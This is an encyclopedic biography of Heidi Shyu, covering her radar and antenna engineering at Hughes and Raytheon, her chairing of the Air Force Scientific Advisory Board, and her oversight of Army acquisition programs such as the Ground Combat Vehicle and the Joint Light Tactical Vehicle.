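# Heidi Shyu: from radar engineer to Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering

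## Shyu's education and the offices she held

Heidi Shyu (born 1953) is a Taiwanese-born American engineer who spent three decades in the defense industry, much of it working on military radar. She then oversaw the development and purchase of weapons and other equipment for the US Army. From July 2021 to January 2025 she was Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In that higher-ranking job she oversaw research and prototypes for all the armed services but was not responsible for buying weapons.

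The outline below follows her own curriculum vitae, which Avio, an Italian rocket maker, has published.

| Years | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1989 | Hughes Aircraft | Various engineering posts |
| 1989–1990 | Grumman | Principal engineer |
| 1990–1991 | Litton | Senior staff engineer |
| 1992–1997 | Hughes Aircraft | Project manager, then laboratory manager |
| 1997–2010 | Raytheon | Director, rising to corporate vice president |
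| 2010–2016 | US Army | Principal deputy, acting chief, then Assistant Secretary |
| 2016–2021 | Heidi Shyu Inc. | Consultant |
| 2021–2025 | Department of Defense | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| 2025– | HON Heidi Shyu, LLC | Consultant |

Shyu first studied mathematics in Canada, earning a bachelor's degree from the University of New Brunswick in 1976 and a master's from the University of Toronto in 1977. She then studied engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she earned a master's in systems science, which was part of electrical engineering there, in 1981. In 1982 she earned UCLA's Engineer degree, a graduate qualification between a master's and a doctorate. She held a Hughes Fellowship from 1978 to 1982 and worked for the company while she studied. Her only doctorate is an honorary one, which New Brunswick awarded her in 2017.

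In *Honorable Heidi Shyu Opening Statement for Senate Confirmation Hearing* (2021), Shyu said that she came from Taiwan at age eleven and a half, and that her grandfather, an air force squadron commander in the Second World War, had trained in the United States for two years.

During her consulting years, Shyu mostly served on boards, often for companies with an interest in defense sales. Between 2016 and 2021 she was a trustee of the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, and chaired the boards of Plasan North America, which makes vehicle armor, and Roboteam North America, a robotics firm. She had left all three boards by the end of the year she returned to government. Since 2025 she has joined the board of Arete and several advisory boards, including one at General Atomics, and in 2026 she added a role at the quantum-computing company Xanadu.

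### What each office controls

The president nominates the holders of both government posts, and the Senate must confirm them. The Army post is Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, and federal law gives its holder overall supervision of those three areas within the Army. Much of the assistant secretary's power is delegated. A later nominee for the job listed five functions that an assistant secretary performs "when delegated" in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Brent Ingraham*. The most important is serving as Army acquisition executive, the civilian responsible for developing and buying the Army's equipment. The assistant secretary also appoints and evaluates the program executive officers, each of whom runs a group of related programs.

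Osborn (2012), in *Shyu sworn in as assistant secretary of Army*, reported that Shyu's organization had 13 program executive offices and a workforce of 42,000. Her curriculum vitae lists 37,000 people and a budget of $23 billion a year for research, development and acquisition.

The job also leaves many decisions to others. Other parts of the Army write the requirements, which state what a new truck or radio must be able to do. The assistant secretary shares influence over the budget with the Army's financial managers, and Congress votes the money. On the largest programs, the Pentagon's acquisition chief can keep the decision on whether to go ahead. In Freedberg's farewell profile, *Heidi Shyu Steps Off The ‘Long Bus’*, Shyu describes the result by comparing a program manager to the driver of a very long bus on which every stakeholder "has a steering wheel and a brake".

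Congress later moved some of that authority back to the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Bruce Jette* (2017) traces the change to the defense acts for fiscal years 2016 and 2017. The 2016 act became law in November 2015, about two months before Shyu left office, so her successors got most of the benefit.

The Pentagon post has a more exacting job description. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, requires a civilian with an extensive background in technology, science or engineering and experience managing complex technological programs. Former regular officers cannot be appointed until seven years after leaving active duty. The Under Secretary sets policy for defense research and engineering and supervises technology development, prototyping, experiments and developmental testing, which engineers do while they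 can still change the design. The Under Secretary is also the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on these matters.

When Shyu became Under Secretary, the office oversaw several agencies, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, and the Missile Defense Agency. By law, the Under Secretary ranks third in the department on matters within the office's own responsibility, but behind the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force on everything else. This matters in practice because those secretaries' departments draw up the spending plans that fund new equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), written by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the Under Secretary more broadly as the department's third-ranking official.

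The chief technology officer advises at nearly every stage of a weapon's life but makes the decision at few of them, and approving production is also outside the job. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment runs that side of the department and is responsible, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Michael Duffey*, for delivering working capabilities to the forces quickly and at scale. A Pentagon directive requires the chief technology officer to advise the acquisition chief on whether a program should start, continue or enter production. In the defense act for fiscal year 2022, Congress also made the chief technology officer the chief technical adviser to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior body that reviews what the services say they need.

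### Why Congress separated research from buying

Until 2018, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics oversaw both research and the department's buying system. Senator Carl Levin put that system's spending at roughly $400 billion a year in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2012). Congress abolished the post in a law of December 23, 2016, effective February 1, 2018, and split its duties between two new under secretaries.

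Lawmakers wanted to give groundbreaking technology more attention and free risky development work from the caution of procurement officials, according to *Heidi Shyu Marching to Confirmation as DOD Technology Chief*, a report by the American Institute of Physics. They worried that the American military was losing its technical lead. Useful technology increasingly came from companies outside the defense sector, and the Pentagon was bad at adopting it. An under secretary with the same title had existed from 1977 to 1986, and the Senate committee credited the holders of that post with leading the "Second Offset", the strategy of beating the Soviet Union through better technology. The legislators who settled the final text in 2016 wrote that the new official should take risks and "have the latitude to fail".

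An official responsible for the cost and schedule of hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases has a strong incentive to prefer technology that already works, while one responsible only for research can tolerate a failed prototype and arguably should have a few.

A successful prototype is of no use to a soldier until somebody buys it, and after the split the buyers work in a different office. The Congressional Research Service recorded critics' fears that the change would widen the "valley of death", the gap in which a proven prototype fails to become a funded program. Legislators recognized the problem but replied that "effective leadership and management" could mitigate any gaps, which leaves a great deal to the two people who run the offices.

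Shyu was the second person the Senate confirmed to the new post of Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The first, Michael Griffin, left in July 2020, and acting officials filled in until she started on July 25, 2021. Her background was unusual for the role because she had run both research and procurement as the Army's assistant secretary. Congress had since split those responsibilities at the under secretary level.

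### One sensor, from the laboratory to the repair shop

Suppose a physicist at an Army laboratory uses research money to build a sensor that lets a truck driver see through dust. The sensor works on a lab bench, but no soldier has asked for it yet. Both the Army's assistant secretary and the Under Secretary would have an interest in it. The assistant secretary is the Army's senior research official. The Under Secretary's job includes unifying research across the services, and a Marine laboratory may well be working on the same thing.

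In the next stage, prototyping, engineers bolt the sensor to half a dozen trucks and soldiers drive them around a desert range at night. The aim is to learn what the technology can do, remove technical risk and hear from the people who would use it before anyone commits to a purchase. The Under Secretary's authority is strongest at this stage because prototyping and developmental testing are clearly within the office's legal powers.

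Even if the trials go well, the Army cannot order a thousand sensors, because no money is set aside for them. The sensor first has to become a program of record, a system with its own approved line in the defense budget. To get that line, it has to be included in the program objective memorandum, the plan in which each service sets out its future spending. Shyu explained the difficulty to senators at her 2021 hearing, AIP reported. Funding arrives two years after the planning, so unless somebody foresaw two years ago that the sensor would be ready now, the Army has to wait about two years to buy it. If the desert trials end in October 2026, the Army has already drafted its plan for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. The first budget with room for the sensor would normally be the next one, which starts in October 2028.

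This wait is a large part of the valley of death. A big contractor can survive it, but the small firm that makes the sensor may have no other orders, and its engineers may leave or turn to commercial customers. Senator Jack Reed, who chaired the hearing, complained that the budget process dates from the 1960s, and Shyu agreed that it can hinder fielding new technology quickly.

The calendar is not the only obstacle. The sensor also needs a written requirement and a program manager willing to fit it to an existing truck, and money alone would supply neither. Neither of the two offices Shyu held can get the sensor across the gap alone. The Under Secretary can pay for more prototyping and argue for the sensor, but cannot add a line to the Army's plan. The Army acquisition executive can argue for that line from inside the Army, where it competes with everything else the Army wants.

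If the Army includes the sensor and Congress funds it, it becomes a program of record and the Army acquisition executive's people manage it. The program then passes through formal decision points called milestones, including Milestone B, which opens full engineering development. The Army would normally make the decision itself for something as small as this sensor. For a major weapon, the Pentagon's acquisition chief may keep the decision, with the research chief as adviser.

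The trucks then carry the sensor for twenty years, during which lenses crack, software needs patches and a supplier closes. Maintaining, repairing and supplying equipment already in service is called sustainment. Shyu told the Senate in 2021 that sustainment makes up 70% of a weapon system's total cost, and development and procurement the other 30%. On those figures, a sensor that cost $30 million to develop and buy would cost another $70 million to sustain.

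She wanted the Pentagon to "flip this ratio", but it is not quite clear what that would mean. The 70% is a share of a system's lifetime cost, while her proposal was about how the department divides its spending between new technology and old equipment. Spending more on research this year would change that division without making any existing truck cheaper to maintain. Better design does lower lifetime costs, for example through parts that last longer or software that the Army can update without going back to the manufacturer. Her statement did call for advanced materials and upgradable software. Those choices come early, and Ingraham told the committee that a program needs a sustainment plan before Milestone B. So a research office can have a considerable effect on upkeep costs, even though sustainment belongs to the acquisition side.

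### When she took over at the Army, and when she left

Short biographies are often unclear about when Shyu's time as Army acquisition chief began and ended. She joined the Army as principal deputy on November 8, 2010, and began running the office as acting assistant secretary on June 4, 2011, according to the official biography in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Honorable Heidi Shyu* (2013). She filled the vacancy left by her predecessor, the retired general Malcolm O'Neill, who had resigned that month, according to Defense Daily's *Nomination For Army Acquisition Chief Heads To Senate*.

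Confirmation took much longer. At her hearing on March 29, 2012, Senator John McCain announced, for reasons unrelated to Shyu, that he would not vote for any civilian defense nominee until the Secretary of Defense satisfied him that the department was obeying the previous year's defense act. The U.S. Senate's *Nominations Confirmed (Civilian)* dates her confirmation to September 22, 2012; the Army biography wrongly gives September 21. She took the oath on October 4, sixteen months after she started the job. Her Army record is therefore best judged from June 2011, though she served in an acting capacity for more than a year.

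Shyu left office at the end of January 2016. The mistaken date of 2015 probably comes from her announcement, since she told her staff in November 2015 that she would leave at the end of January, as Defense One's *Army, Air Force Acquisition Chiefs to Step Down* (2015) reported. *AMC says goodbye to retiring acquisition executive* (Cotton, 2016) describes the farewell ceremony that the Army Materiel Command held on January 19, while she was still in office. Her departure is usually dated to Saturday, January 30, but she gave Sunday, January 31, as the effective date in her note to staff. Inside Defense reported that Katrina McFarland, until then an assistant secretary of defense, took over as acting chief. The White House had not yet named a nominee to replace Shyu.

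## Radar engineering at Hughes and Raytheon, and advice to the Air Force, 1978–2010

Shyu did most of her hands-on engineering at Hughes Aircraft, a Los Angeles company that designed radars for American fighters, though profiles often describe her as a former Raytheon engineer. The CV that Avio published lists her at Raytheon from 1997, always as a director or vice president.

Shyu's CV lists her as manager of the Electromagnetic Systems laboratory at Hughes from 1995 to 1997, but her 2012 answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Questions for Heidi Shyu* place the same job at Raytheon. Air & Space Forces Magazine also placed it at Raytheon when President Biden nominated her as Under Secretary.

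A merger almost certainly explains the difference. General Motors, which owned Hughes, passed Hughes's defense business to Raytheon in a $9.8 billion deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Completes Spinoff, Sale of Hughes Unit*. Raytheon's *Form 8-K* (1998) dates the completion to December 17, 1997, so the laboratory became Raytheon's at about the time she stopped running it. Using Raytheon's name in 2012 was reasonable shorthand, but she did the work at Hughes.

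### Algorithms against jamming

Shyu started work in May 1978 with two mathematics degrees and no engineering degree. *DOD's Chief Technology Officer Shares Career Advice With Women STEM Majors* (Lopez, 2022) reports two stories that rest on her word. At the job interview, she said, a man asked what made her think she was qualified to be an engineer, and she replied that she had come first in a complex analysis course where everyone else was an engineer. She also recalled that a senior scientist had been stuck on an equation for months, and that she took the problem home on a Friday and solved it in an hour the next morning.

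Her main work in those years was on algorithms that helped the radars of the F-15 and F/A-18 fighters detect, identify and counter jammers. A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and times the echo to work out how far away a target is. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the reflection spreads out again on its way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength. A signal from a jammer on the target makes only one trip, so it falls only to a quarter. At long range, even a fairly weak jammer can therefore drown out the echo.

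Some jammers flood the radar's frequencies with noise. Others copy the radar's pulse and send it back slightly late, which makes the target look farther away than it is. An algorithm can detect jamming by checking for energy when no echo should be arriving, and can identify the type of jammer from the shape of the signal, because steady noise looks different from a copied pulse. The radar might switch to another frequency to avoid noise. It might reject a false target if the signal lacks the change in frequency that the target's apparent movement should produce. These techniques are standard, but Shyu's CV gives only the purpose of her algorithms, not the methods, so she may have used others.

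She also simulated the air-to-air radar modes of the F-14, F-15 and F/A-18, and the messages the aircraft send to their missiles. Hughes gave her a performance award each year from 1986 to 1988.

From 1989 to 1990, Shyu led a study at Grumman of how to protect JSTARS, a large aircraft that tracks ground vehicles by radar, from surface-to-air and air-to-air missiles. She then managed a team at Litton that was developing a portable octane analyzer, which tests fuel.

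She returned to Hughes in 1992 to manage research on cheaper radars for DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Three years later she took over the antenna laboratory, where more than 90 people designed and tested antennas for aircraft, spacecraft and ground stations. The laboratory also had ranges for measuring how strongly objects reflect radar, which is central to designing stealth aircraft.

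### How the tile array works

In 1997 Shyu became director of antenna technologies for the Joint Strike Fighter, a planned aircraft for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Ramsey (2001) wrote in *JSF Down the Wire* that the program could reach 5,000 aircraft and $300 billion. Shyu's team developed a "tile" version of the active electronically scanned array. This type of radar antenna is made of many small transmit-and-receive units and steers its beam by timing their signals instead of turning.

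Hughes had started on the problem before she took the post. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that Hughes and its rival Westinghouse had won contracts in February 1996 to demonstrate a light, cheap array for the fighter's nose. Warwick thought the fighter would probably never be built as planned if the electronics missed their price targets.

An older fighter radar has a single transmitter and a flat antenna that motors swing from side to side. An active array stays still. The F-22 fighter's array, for example, has about 2,000 units, each sending out its own small wave. In directions where the waves arrive in step, they add up to a strong beam, and elsewhere they largely cancel out. The computer chooses the direction by making each unit lag its neighbor by a fixed fraction of a wave cycle. IEEE's *Phased Array Antennas* gives the size of that lag:

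phase step = 2π · d · sin θ / λ

Here d is the distance between neighboring units, θ is the angle between the beam and straight ahead, and λ is the wavelength. At 10 gigahertz, a typical frequency for a fighter radar, the wavelength is 3 cm. Suppose the units are 1.5 cm apart and the pilot needs the beam 30° to the right. The sine of 30° is one half, so the formula gives π/2, or 90°, a quarter of a cycle.

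A wave heading 30° to the right travels 0.75 cm farther from each unit than from the next unit to its right. That is a quarter of the wavelength, so for the waves to line up, each unit has to transmit a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, after the neighbor on its left. To move the beam to 10°, the computer reduces this delay to about 31°. The change takes microseconds, so the radar can keep returning to a target it is tracking while it searches the rest of the sky.

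The example also shows why engineers needed small units. If the spacing is much more than half a wavelength, the array can produce unwanted extra beams. At 10 gigahertz, half a wavelength is 1.5 cm, so each unit has to fit behind a patch of antenna about that wide. Earlier designs used long, thin modules called "bricks", with the electronics extending back behind the antenna's face. In a tile array, the electronics lie in flat layers parallel to the face, and several units share one package. Kington (2007), in *Radar activity*, described Raytheon's production tiles as 2.5 cm cubes with four transmit-and-receive channels each. If the channels sit two by two, they are about 1.25 cm apart, close to the spacing in the example.

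Sharing packages, power supplies and circuits saves weight. Raytheon's Tom Kennedy told Lewis and Warwick that the company's new array weighed a quarter as much as an equivalent earlier one. His colleague Mike Henchey told Kington it weighed about half as much as a brick antenna of 400 to 500 pounds. Both men worked for the company selling the array and may have been comparing it with different older ones, but even by Henchey's estimate, it would make a fighter's nose at least 200 pounds lighter.

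Flat construction also cuts costs, because boards standing on edge behind the antenna need many cables and connectors for power and signals. Carlson estimated in *Tile Arrays Accelerate the Evolution to Next Generation Radar* that boards and cabling make up nearly half the cost of an array, and that tiles can reduce the cost for a given power more than fivefold. Carlson worked for a company that makes tiles for weather and air traffic radars, so the fivefold figure probably should not be applied to a fighter radar, though the reasons for the saving are much the same.

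Active arrays of either type are also more reliable. An older radar stops working when its single transmitter fails, but an active array loses only a little performance with each failed unit. Kington reported that an active array can keep working after losing about 5% of its units, while Lewis and Warwick put the limit at up to 10%.

### Boeing's Joint Strike Fighter and the Navy's F/A-18

At Raytheon, Shyu worked on Boeing's entry in the competition to build the Joint Strike Fighter, which Lockheed Martin won. Raytheon supplied the radar for Boeing's entry, while Northrop Grumman, which had absorbed the Westinghouse radar business, supplied it for Lockheed Martin's. From 1999 Shyu led Raytheon's work on combining Boeing's radar with electronic warfare, the detection and jamming of enemy signals. In 2001 she took charge of all sensor development for Boeing's team, including infrared sensors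 and the central processor, and sat on Boeing's executive council for the project.

Boeing tested the electronics in a converted 737 airliner. Ramsey reported 75 flights and nearly 170 flying hours between December 1999 and August 2000. In a June exercise in New Mexico, the 737 found a target and passed its position to an F-15, which attacked without switching on its own radar. Boeing's engineers then replaced the 737's radar with a lighter Raytheon active array that used less power. The aircraft flew again 11 days later, and the lead test engineer called the performance the same or better.

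This gives some support to Shyu's statement that her team demonstrated the tile array "in record time while far-exceeding all requirements". The lighter radar may well have been the tile design, though Ramsey does not say so. Boeing credited the quick change to its own open computer architecture, and a Boeing engineer's praise does not show that the radar exceeded the Pentagon's requirements.

Shyu was a director of radar and electronic warfare sensors for Boeing's X-32, which competed to become the Joint Strike Fighter but never entered production. Air & Space Forces Magazine was therefore misleading when it said she held that title "on the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter". Lockheed Martin's X-35 beat the X-32 and became the F-35, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-32A*. The F-35's radar is the AN/APG-81, selected in 2001, according to Northrop Grumman's *AN/APG-81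 Active Electronically Scanned Array (AESA)*.

According to her CV, the tile technology also passed to the F/A-18, and good evidence from outside Raytheon supports this. Cormier reported in *F/A-18 AESA* that the new F/A-18 radar had a tile array. Commander Dave Dunaway, who managed the radar program for the Navy, told Cormier that it was "basically the same antenna that Boeing and Raytheon had proposed for the JSF".

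The transfer began well before Boeing lost the fighter contest. In November 1999, Boeing announced that it had chosen Raytheon over Northrop Grumman to develop an active array for the F/A-18E/F, which Boeing also built (Boeing, 1999). Full development started in February 2001. By late 2002, engineers at Raytheon's laboratory in El Segundo, California, were using the radar, the APG-79, to image Catalina Island, 50 km away. The planned total was 437 radars, according to *AESA enters full-rate production*, published by NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command. Raytheon also put tiles into a new radar for the F-15C, so the technology reached both aircraft families for which Shyu had developed anti-jamming algorithms as a young engineer.

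Shyu contributed substantially to this success by leading development of the antenna, which made the radar light and quick to steer. But Kennedy managed the whole APG-79 program, which also needed a new receiver, processor and software. Northrop Grumman was also making arrays lighter. One of its managers told Ramsey that its rival radar had twice the functions of older ones at half the weight and cost.

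The National Academy of Engineering elected Shyu a member in 2019, which it describes as among the highest professional distinctions for an engineer. When Biden nominated her, Mark Lewis, who had recently been the Pentagon's acting research chief, called her "one of our nation's leading experts in electronic warfare and radar systems."

### From running projects to setting strategy

In 2002 Shyu became vice president of unmanned and reconnaissance systems in Raytheon's Space and Airborne Systems division. The job made her responsible for a business that supplied the radar and cameras for Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, as well as sensors for the U-2 spy plane and an experimental Air Force combat drone. She describes the business as rapidly growing but gives no sales figures.

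Her next jobs were further from individual products. As the division's technical director from 2004 to 2007, she reviewed and advised on its research. She then spent two years as Raytheon's corporate vice president of technology and research, in effect its chief technology officer. She chaired the company's technology council and managed a fund for employees' ideas. In 2009 she returned to the division, which had sales of $4.5 billion, to guide its technology strategy. In *Heidi Shyu* (2010), a profile from the optics society SPIE, she described a typical day of meetings in which she asked other engineers about their work and encouraged them to think more broadly.

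By her own account, Shyu increased patent disclosures by 54% in two years as corporate technology chief, though she gives no starting number. A disclosure is an employee's report of an invention that might deserve a patent, and many never lead to one. She also introduced the company's measures of innovation, so some of the rise may have come from employees reporting more of their inventions once managers started counting them.

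### Advising the Air Force

While working at Raytheon, Shyu served on the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board from 2000 to 2010, as vice chair from 2003 to 2005 and chair from 2005 to 2008. The board, which had about 50 members in her time, consists of scientists, engineers and retired officers who study technical questions for the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff, the service's top general. They also review the quality of the Air Force Research Laboratory's work every year.

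Air Force leaders choose the topics for the Scientific Advisory Board's studies, and a panel of members investigates each one and briefs the leaders on its findings. For example, the task of a 2007 study, as set out in the board's *Implications of Cyber Warfare*, was to help the Air Force understand what it could do in cyber warfare and where it was most vulnerable. As chair, Shyu led the group of senior members that reviewed all the board's studies, usually three to five a year. The panels did the detailed work, so she deserves credit more for overseeing the studies than for their individual findings.

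A 2006 study of ways to save fuel found that changes such as winglets, the upturned tips on many airliners' wings, could improve fuel efficiency by up to 7%. The National Academies later cited this finding and thought winglets might suit much of the Air Force's fleet of large aircraft, though not every type.

The board's study of air operations in cities came out in the fall of 2006. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2007), the board concluded that the Air Force needed to get better at urban warfare, and recommended new ways of operating over cities and research on weapons designed for built-up areas. Members did the study in the summer of 2005, the year Shyu moved from vice chair to chair, so she may not yet have been in charge. The study she personally led in 2008, on theater ballistic missiles, is classified.

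Throughout this decade she worked for a company that sold sensors to the Air Force. This was legal and fairly normal for such a board, since many of the people who know most about military radar work for the companies that build it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory boards to have a fair balance of viewpoints, and a government official must call or approve their meetings. Outside experts on such boards generally serve as "special government employees", who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year.

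Federal criminal law bars these part-time advisers from taking part in a particular matter, such as a contract, that would affect their own finances or their employer's. Officials can grant a waiver if the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict. A standing exemption also covers advice on broader matters that affect the employer only as one company among many. Under these rules, a Raytheon executive could normally help assess winglets or urban warfare but could not help choose the winner of a radar contract that Raytheon wanted.

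Some of Shyu's assignments fell between those two cases. In 2002 she led the panel that reviewed the Air Force Research Laboratory's sensors directorate while running Raytheon's reconnaissance sensor business. In 2010 she co-chaired a study of next-generation electronic warfare while setting technology strategy for a division that sold electronic warfare equipment. Neither job involved awarding a contract, but such advice can influence which technologies the Air Force later pays for. Advisers normally file their financial disclosures confidentially, so outsiders can't easily judge how the Air Force handled the overlap.

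## Running Army acquisition, 2010–2016

Shyu had worked full-time only for private companies before she joined the Army in November 2010, and within a year she was running its $23 billion acquisition operation. In her first months, as principal deputy, she began regular reviews of the Army's programs, according to the CV that Avio published. The reviews covered twelve program executive offices and used the same measures for all of them, which makes it easier to compare, say, a helicopter program with a radio program and see which is slipping. She set up similar reviews of Army contracting, led technical examinations of troubled programs and drew up plans for their recovery. The CV doesn't name those troubled programs or give any results, so it is hard to tell how much the reviews achieved.

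Budgets were tightening as Shyu took over. The Budget Control Act of 2011 limited defense spending and set up automatic cuts, known as sequestration, that would take effect if Congress could not agree on savings. By early 2012 the Army planned to cut 80,000 active-duty soldiers. When the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Shyu that year to name the most serious problem in managing Army acquisition, she cited uncertainty about how far budgets would fall.

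She had limited control over how the Army spent what remained. In 2012 the Army did not need more M1 Abrams tanks. It estimated that closing the production line and reopening it later would cost $600 million to $800 million, compared with about $2.8 billion to keep it running at the lowest workable rate. Early results from a RAND study supported the Army's analysis. Congress still funded tank upgrades that the president had not requested, which kept the line open.

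### Why Army programs overran

At Shyu's nomination hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2012, Senator Levin cited a 2011 review of Army acquisition known as the Decker-Wagner report. Since 2004, he said, the Army had spent more than $3 billion a year, over a third of its budget for developing major weapons, on programs it later canceled. Senator McCain called the Army "particularly unsuccessful" at managing major programs.

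In her written answers to the committee, Shyu blamed much of the cost growth on "the instability of requirements, combined with a reliance on immature technologies". If the Army asks for thicker armor after engineers have designed a vehicle's suspension, the engineers may have to redesign the suspension, engine and brakes. If the vehicle depends on a sensor that doesn't work yet, the whole program may have to wait for it while the Army keeps paying the engineers.

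Shyu wrote that Future Combat Systems, her main example, had suffered from both problems. The Army planned to link the program's 18 crewed and uncrewed systems through one network. Defense Secretary Robert Gates moved to cancel the crewed vehicles in 2009.

Shyu proposed having experts review each technology before it entered a program of record, and using competing prototypes more often. She also backed boards that could drop overly expensive requirements. The Army already had a fund for maturing promising technology, but had requested only $25 million for it in fiscal year 2013, about a tenth of one percent of the $23 billion she says she oversaw.

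### The Nunn-McCurdy law and her test for ending a program

The Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon rises too far above its baseline, the estimate that officials approved when full development began. A breach is "significant" at 15% over the current baseline or 30% over the original one, and "critical" at 25% or 50%. Measuring against the original baseline stops officials from hiding growth by repeatedly revising the current one. In 2012 the Senate committee said that nearly half of major defense programs had exceeded the law's limits.

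Suppose the Army plans to spend $1 billion developing a truck and then buy 10,000 of them at $300,000 each. The total is $4 billion, or $400,000 per truck. If the factory price rises to $370,000, the cost per truck including development rises 17.5% to $470,000, which is a significant breach. A factory price of $400,000 would bring that cost to $500,000, a 25% increase and a critical breach.

If the factory price stays at $300,000 but the Army halves its order to save money, it spends $2.5 billion on 5,000 trucks. That is again $500,000 per truck and a critical breach, though nobody has overspent. Shyu warned the committee that cutting purchases could cause such breaches. For breaches with other causes, she promised to investigate and prevent a recurrence.

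After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must end the program or certify that it meets five conditions. The program must be essential to national security, have no acceptable cheaper alternative, have reasonable new cost estimates, be under adequate management, and be a higher priority than the programs that would lose funding to pay for it.

Shyu said she would decide case by case whether to recommend ending a program. She would look first at the causes of the cost growth, then at national security, cheaper alternatives, the soundness of the estimates and the program's management. Her test matched four of the law's five conditions but left out the comparison with other programs, which matters when budgets are shrinking because a well-run program can still be a poor use of the money.

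### The Ground Combat Vehicle

The Army wanted the Ground Combat Vehicle to replace the Bradley, which carries infantry into battle. The new vehicle had to hold a full squad of nine soldiers and protect them from roadside bombs.

Malcolm O'Neill, then the Army's acquisition chief, canceled the first Ground Combat Vehicle competition in August 2010, before Shyu arrived. Reviewers from the Army and the Pentagon had found that the vehicle had too many required capabilities to be affordable and relied on too many immature technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program*. Early estimates reportedly exceeded $20 million per vehicle. The Army issued new terms on November 30, three weeks after Shyu became O'Neill's deputy, so she probably had little part in writing them. They set a target price of $9 million to $10.5 million per vehicle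 and required each company to pay any development costs above a $450 million ceiling.

Shyu was the Army's acting acquisition chief when the program entered technology development, but Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, approved that step. On August 17, 2011, Carter authorized the contracts on condition that the average procurement cost per vehicle stayed within $13 million and the first production vehicle arrived within seven years. The next day the Army awarded $439.7 million to a team led by General Dynamics and $449.9 million to BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman.

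A losing team, SAIC and Boeing, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on contract disputes. Work stopped until December 5, when the GAO ruled that the Army's choice was reasonable and followed its published criteria. The Army had identified 20 significant weaknesses in the losing proposal and was especially worried about its protection against roadside bombs. The GAO did not consider whether the Army should buy the vehicle at all. The dispute delayed the program by a year, and the Pentagon cut $1.7 billion from its five-year budget.

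The price was also in doubt. Feickert reported in *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program* (2012) that the Army still expected to pay $9 million to $10.5 million per vehicle, while the Pentagon's independent cost office estimated $16 million to $17 million. On the higher estimate, 1,800 vehicles would cost the Army another $7.2 billion. The Army attributed the gap to "different methodologies".

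The Army's uniformed leaders had more say than Shyu over the vehicle's requirements. They ranked soldiers' survival first and let industry decide the weight, and by 2010 some estimates had reached 70 tons. General George Casey, then Army chief of staff, wanted something much lighter because heavy vehicles were impractical in city fighting.

In January 2013 Frank Kendall, who had succeeded Carter, extended technology development by six months so that the companies could adapt their designs to cheaper requirements. He also decided to pay for one company instead of two in the next phase. Kendall estimated the total savings at more than $4 billion over six years, according to the Congressional Research Service, which also reported concern that the Army would lose the benefits of competition.

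In January 2014, Congress provided only $100.2 million of the $592.2 million the administration had requested for fiscal year 2014. Five weeks later, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said he had accepted the Army's recommendation to end the program. He did not say who in the Army had made it, but Shyu and General Raymond Odierno, the chief of staff by then, would both normally have had a say. Including extensions in 2013, the Army had awarded about $1.2 billion in development contracts for the vehicle, which never entered production.

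Army officials said the program had no development problems and ended only because of the budget. The budget explanation is plausible after a cut of more than 80%. The reported lack of problems is weaker evidence of good management than it sounds, because under the 2010 schedule the first full prototype was not due until the start of fiscal year 2016, and the hardest engineering problems might still have been ahead.

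### The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) is an Army and Marine Corps truch that offers much better protection than the Humvee. Its development also began before Shyu joined the government. Three industry teams won technology development awards in October 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)* (2016), and the Army asked for proposals for the next phase on January 26, 2012.

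Before issuing that request, the Army and Marine Corps spent about a year reviewing the requirements. Lieutenant General Robert Lennox, who worked for the chief of staff, said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Army Modernization* (2012) that this had lowered the expected price per truck from about $450,000 to about $250,000. He credited Shyu and her military deputy, Lieutenant General William Phillips, with leading the effort to give up some requirements to make the truck more affordable.

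This is the best evidence that Shyu herself improved a major Army program. Lennox was a colleague speaking two days before her confirmation hearing, so he was probably being somewhat generous, but he did not report to her and had no obvious need to single her out. The Marine Corps and the Army's requirements staff also had to agree to the changes, and they deserve a good part of the credit.

Oshkosh, Lockheed Martin and AM General built competing prototypes from 2012 and submitted production bids by February 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV)* (2015). The companies could offer to sell the Army the technical data for their trucks. The Army did not have such data for the Stryker armored vehicle, and in January 2012 Shyu notified Congress that only one company could build and maintain the vehicle. This led to a contract worth an estimated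 $5.1 billion without competition. The Army had not asked for the data in the original Stryker competition, and the manufacturer had so far refused to sell it.

On August 25, 2015, five months before Shyu left office, the Army chose Oshkosh to build the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV). The contract was worth up to $6.75 billion with all its options, according to the U.S. Army's *JLTV enters low rate production* (2015). Shyu said she was "tremendously proud" of the program team and that the truck remained on budget.

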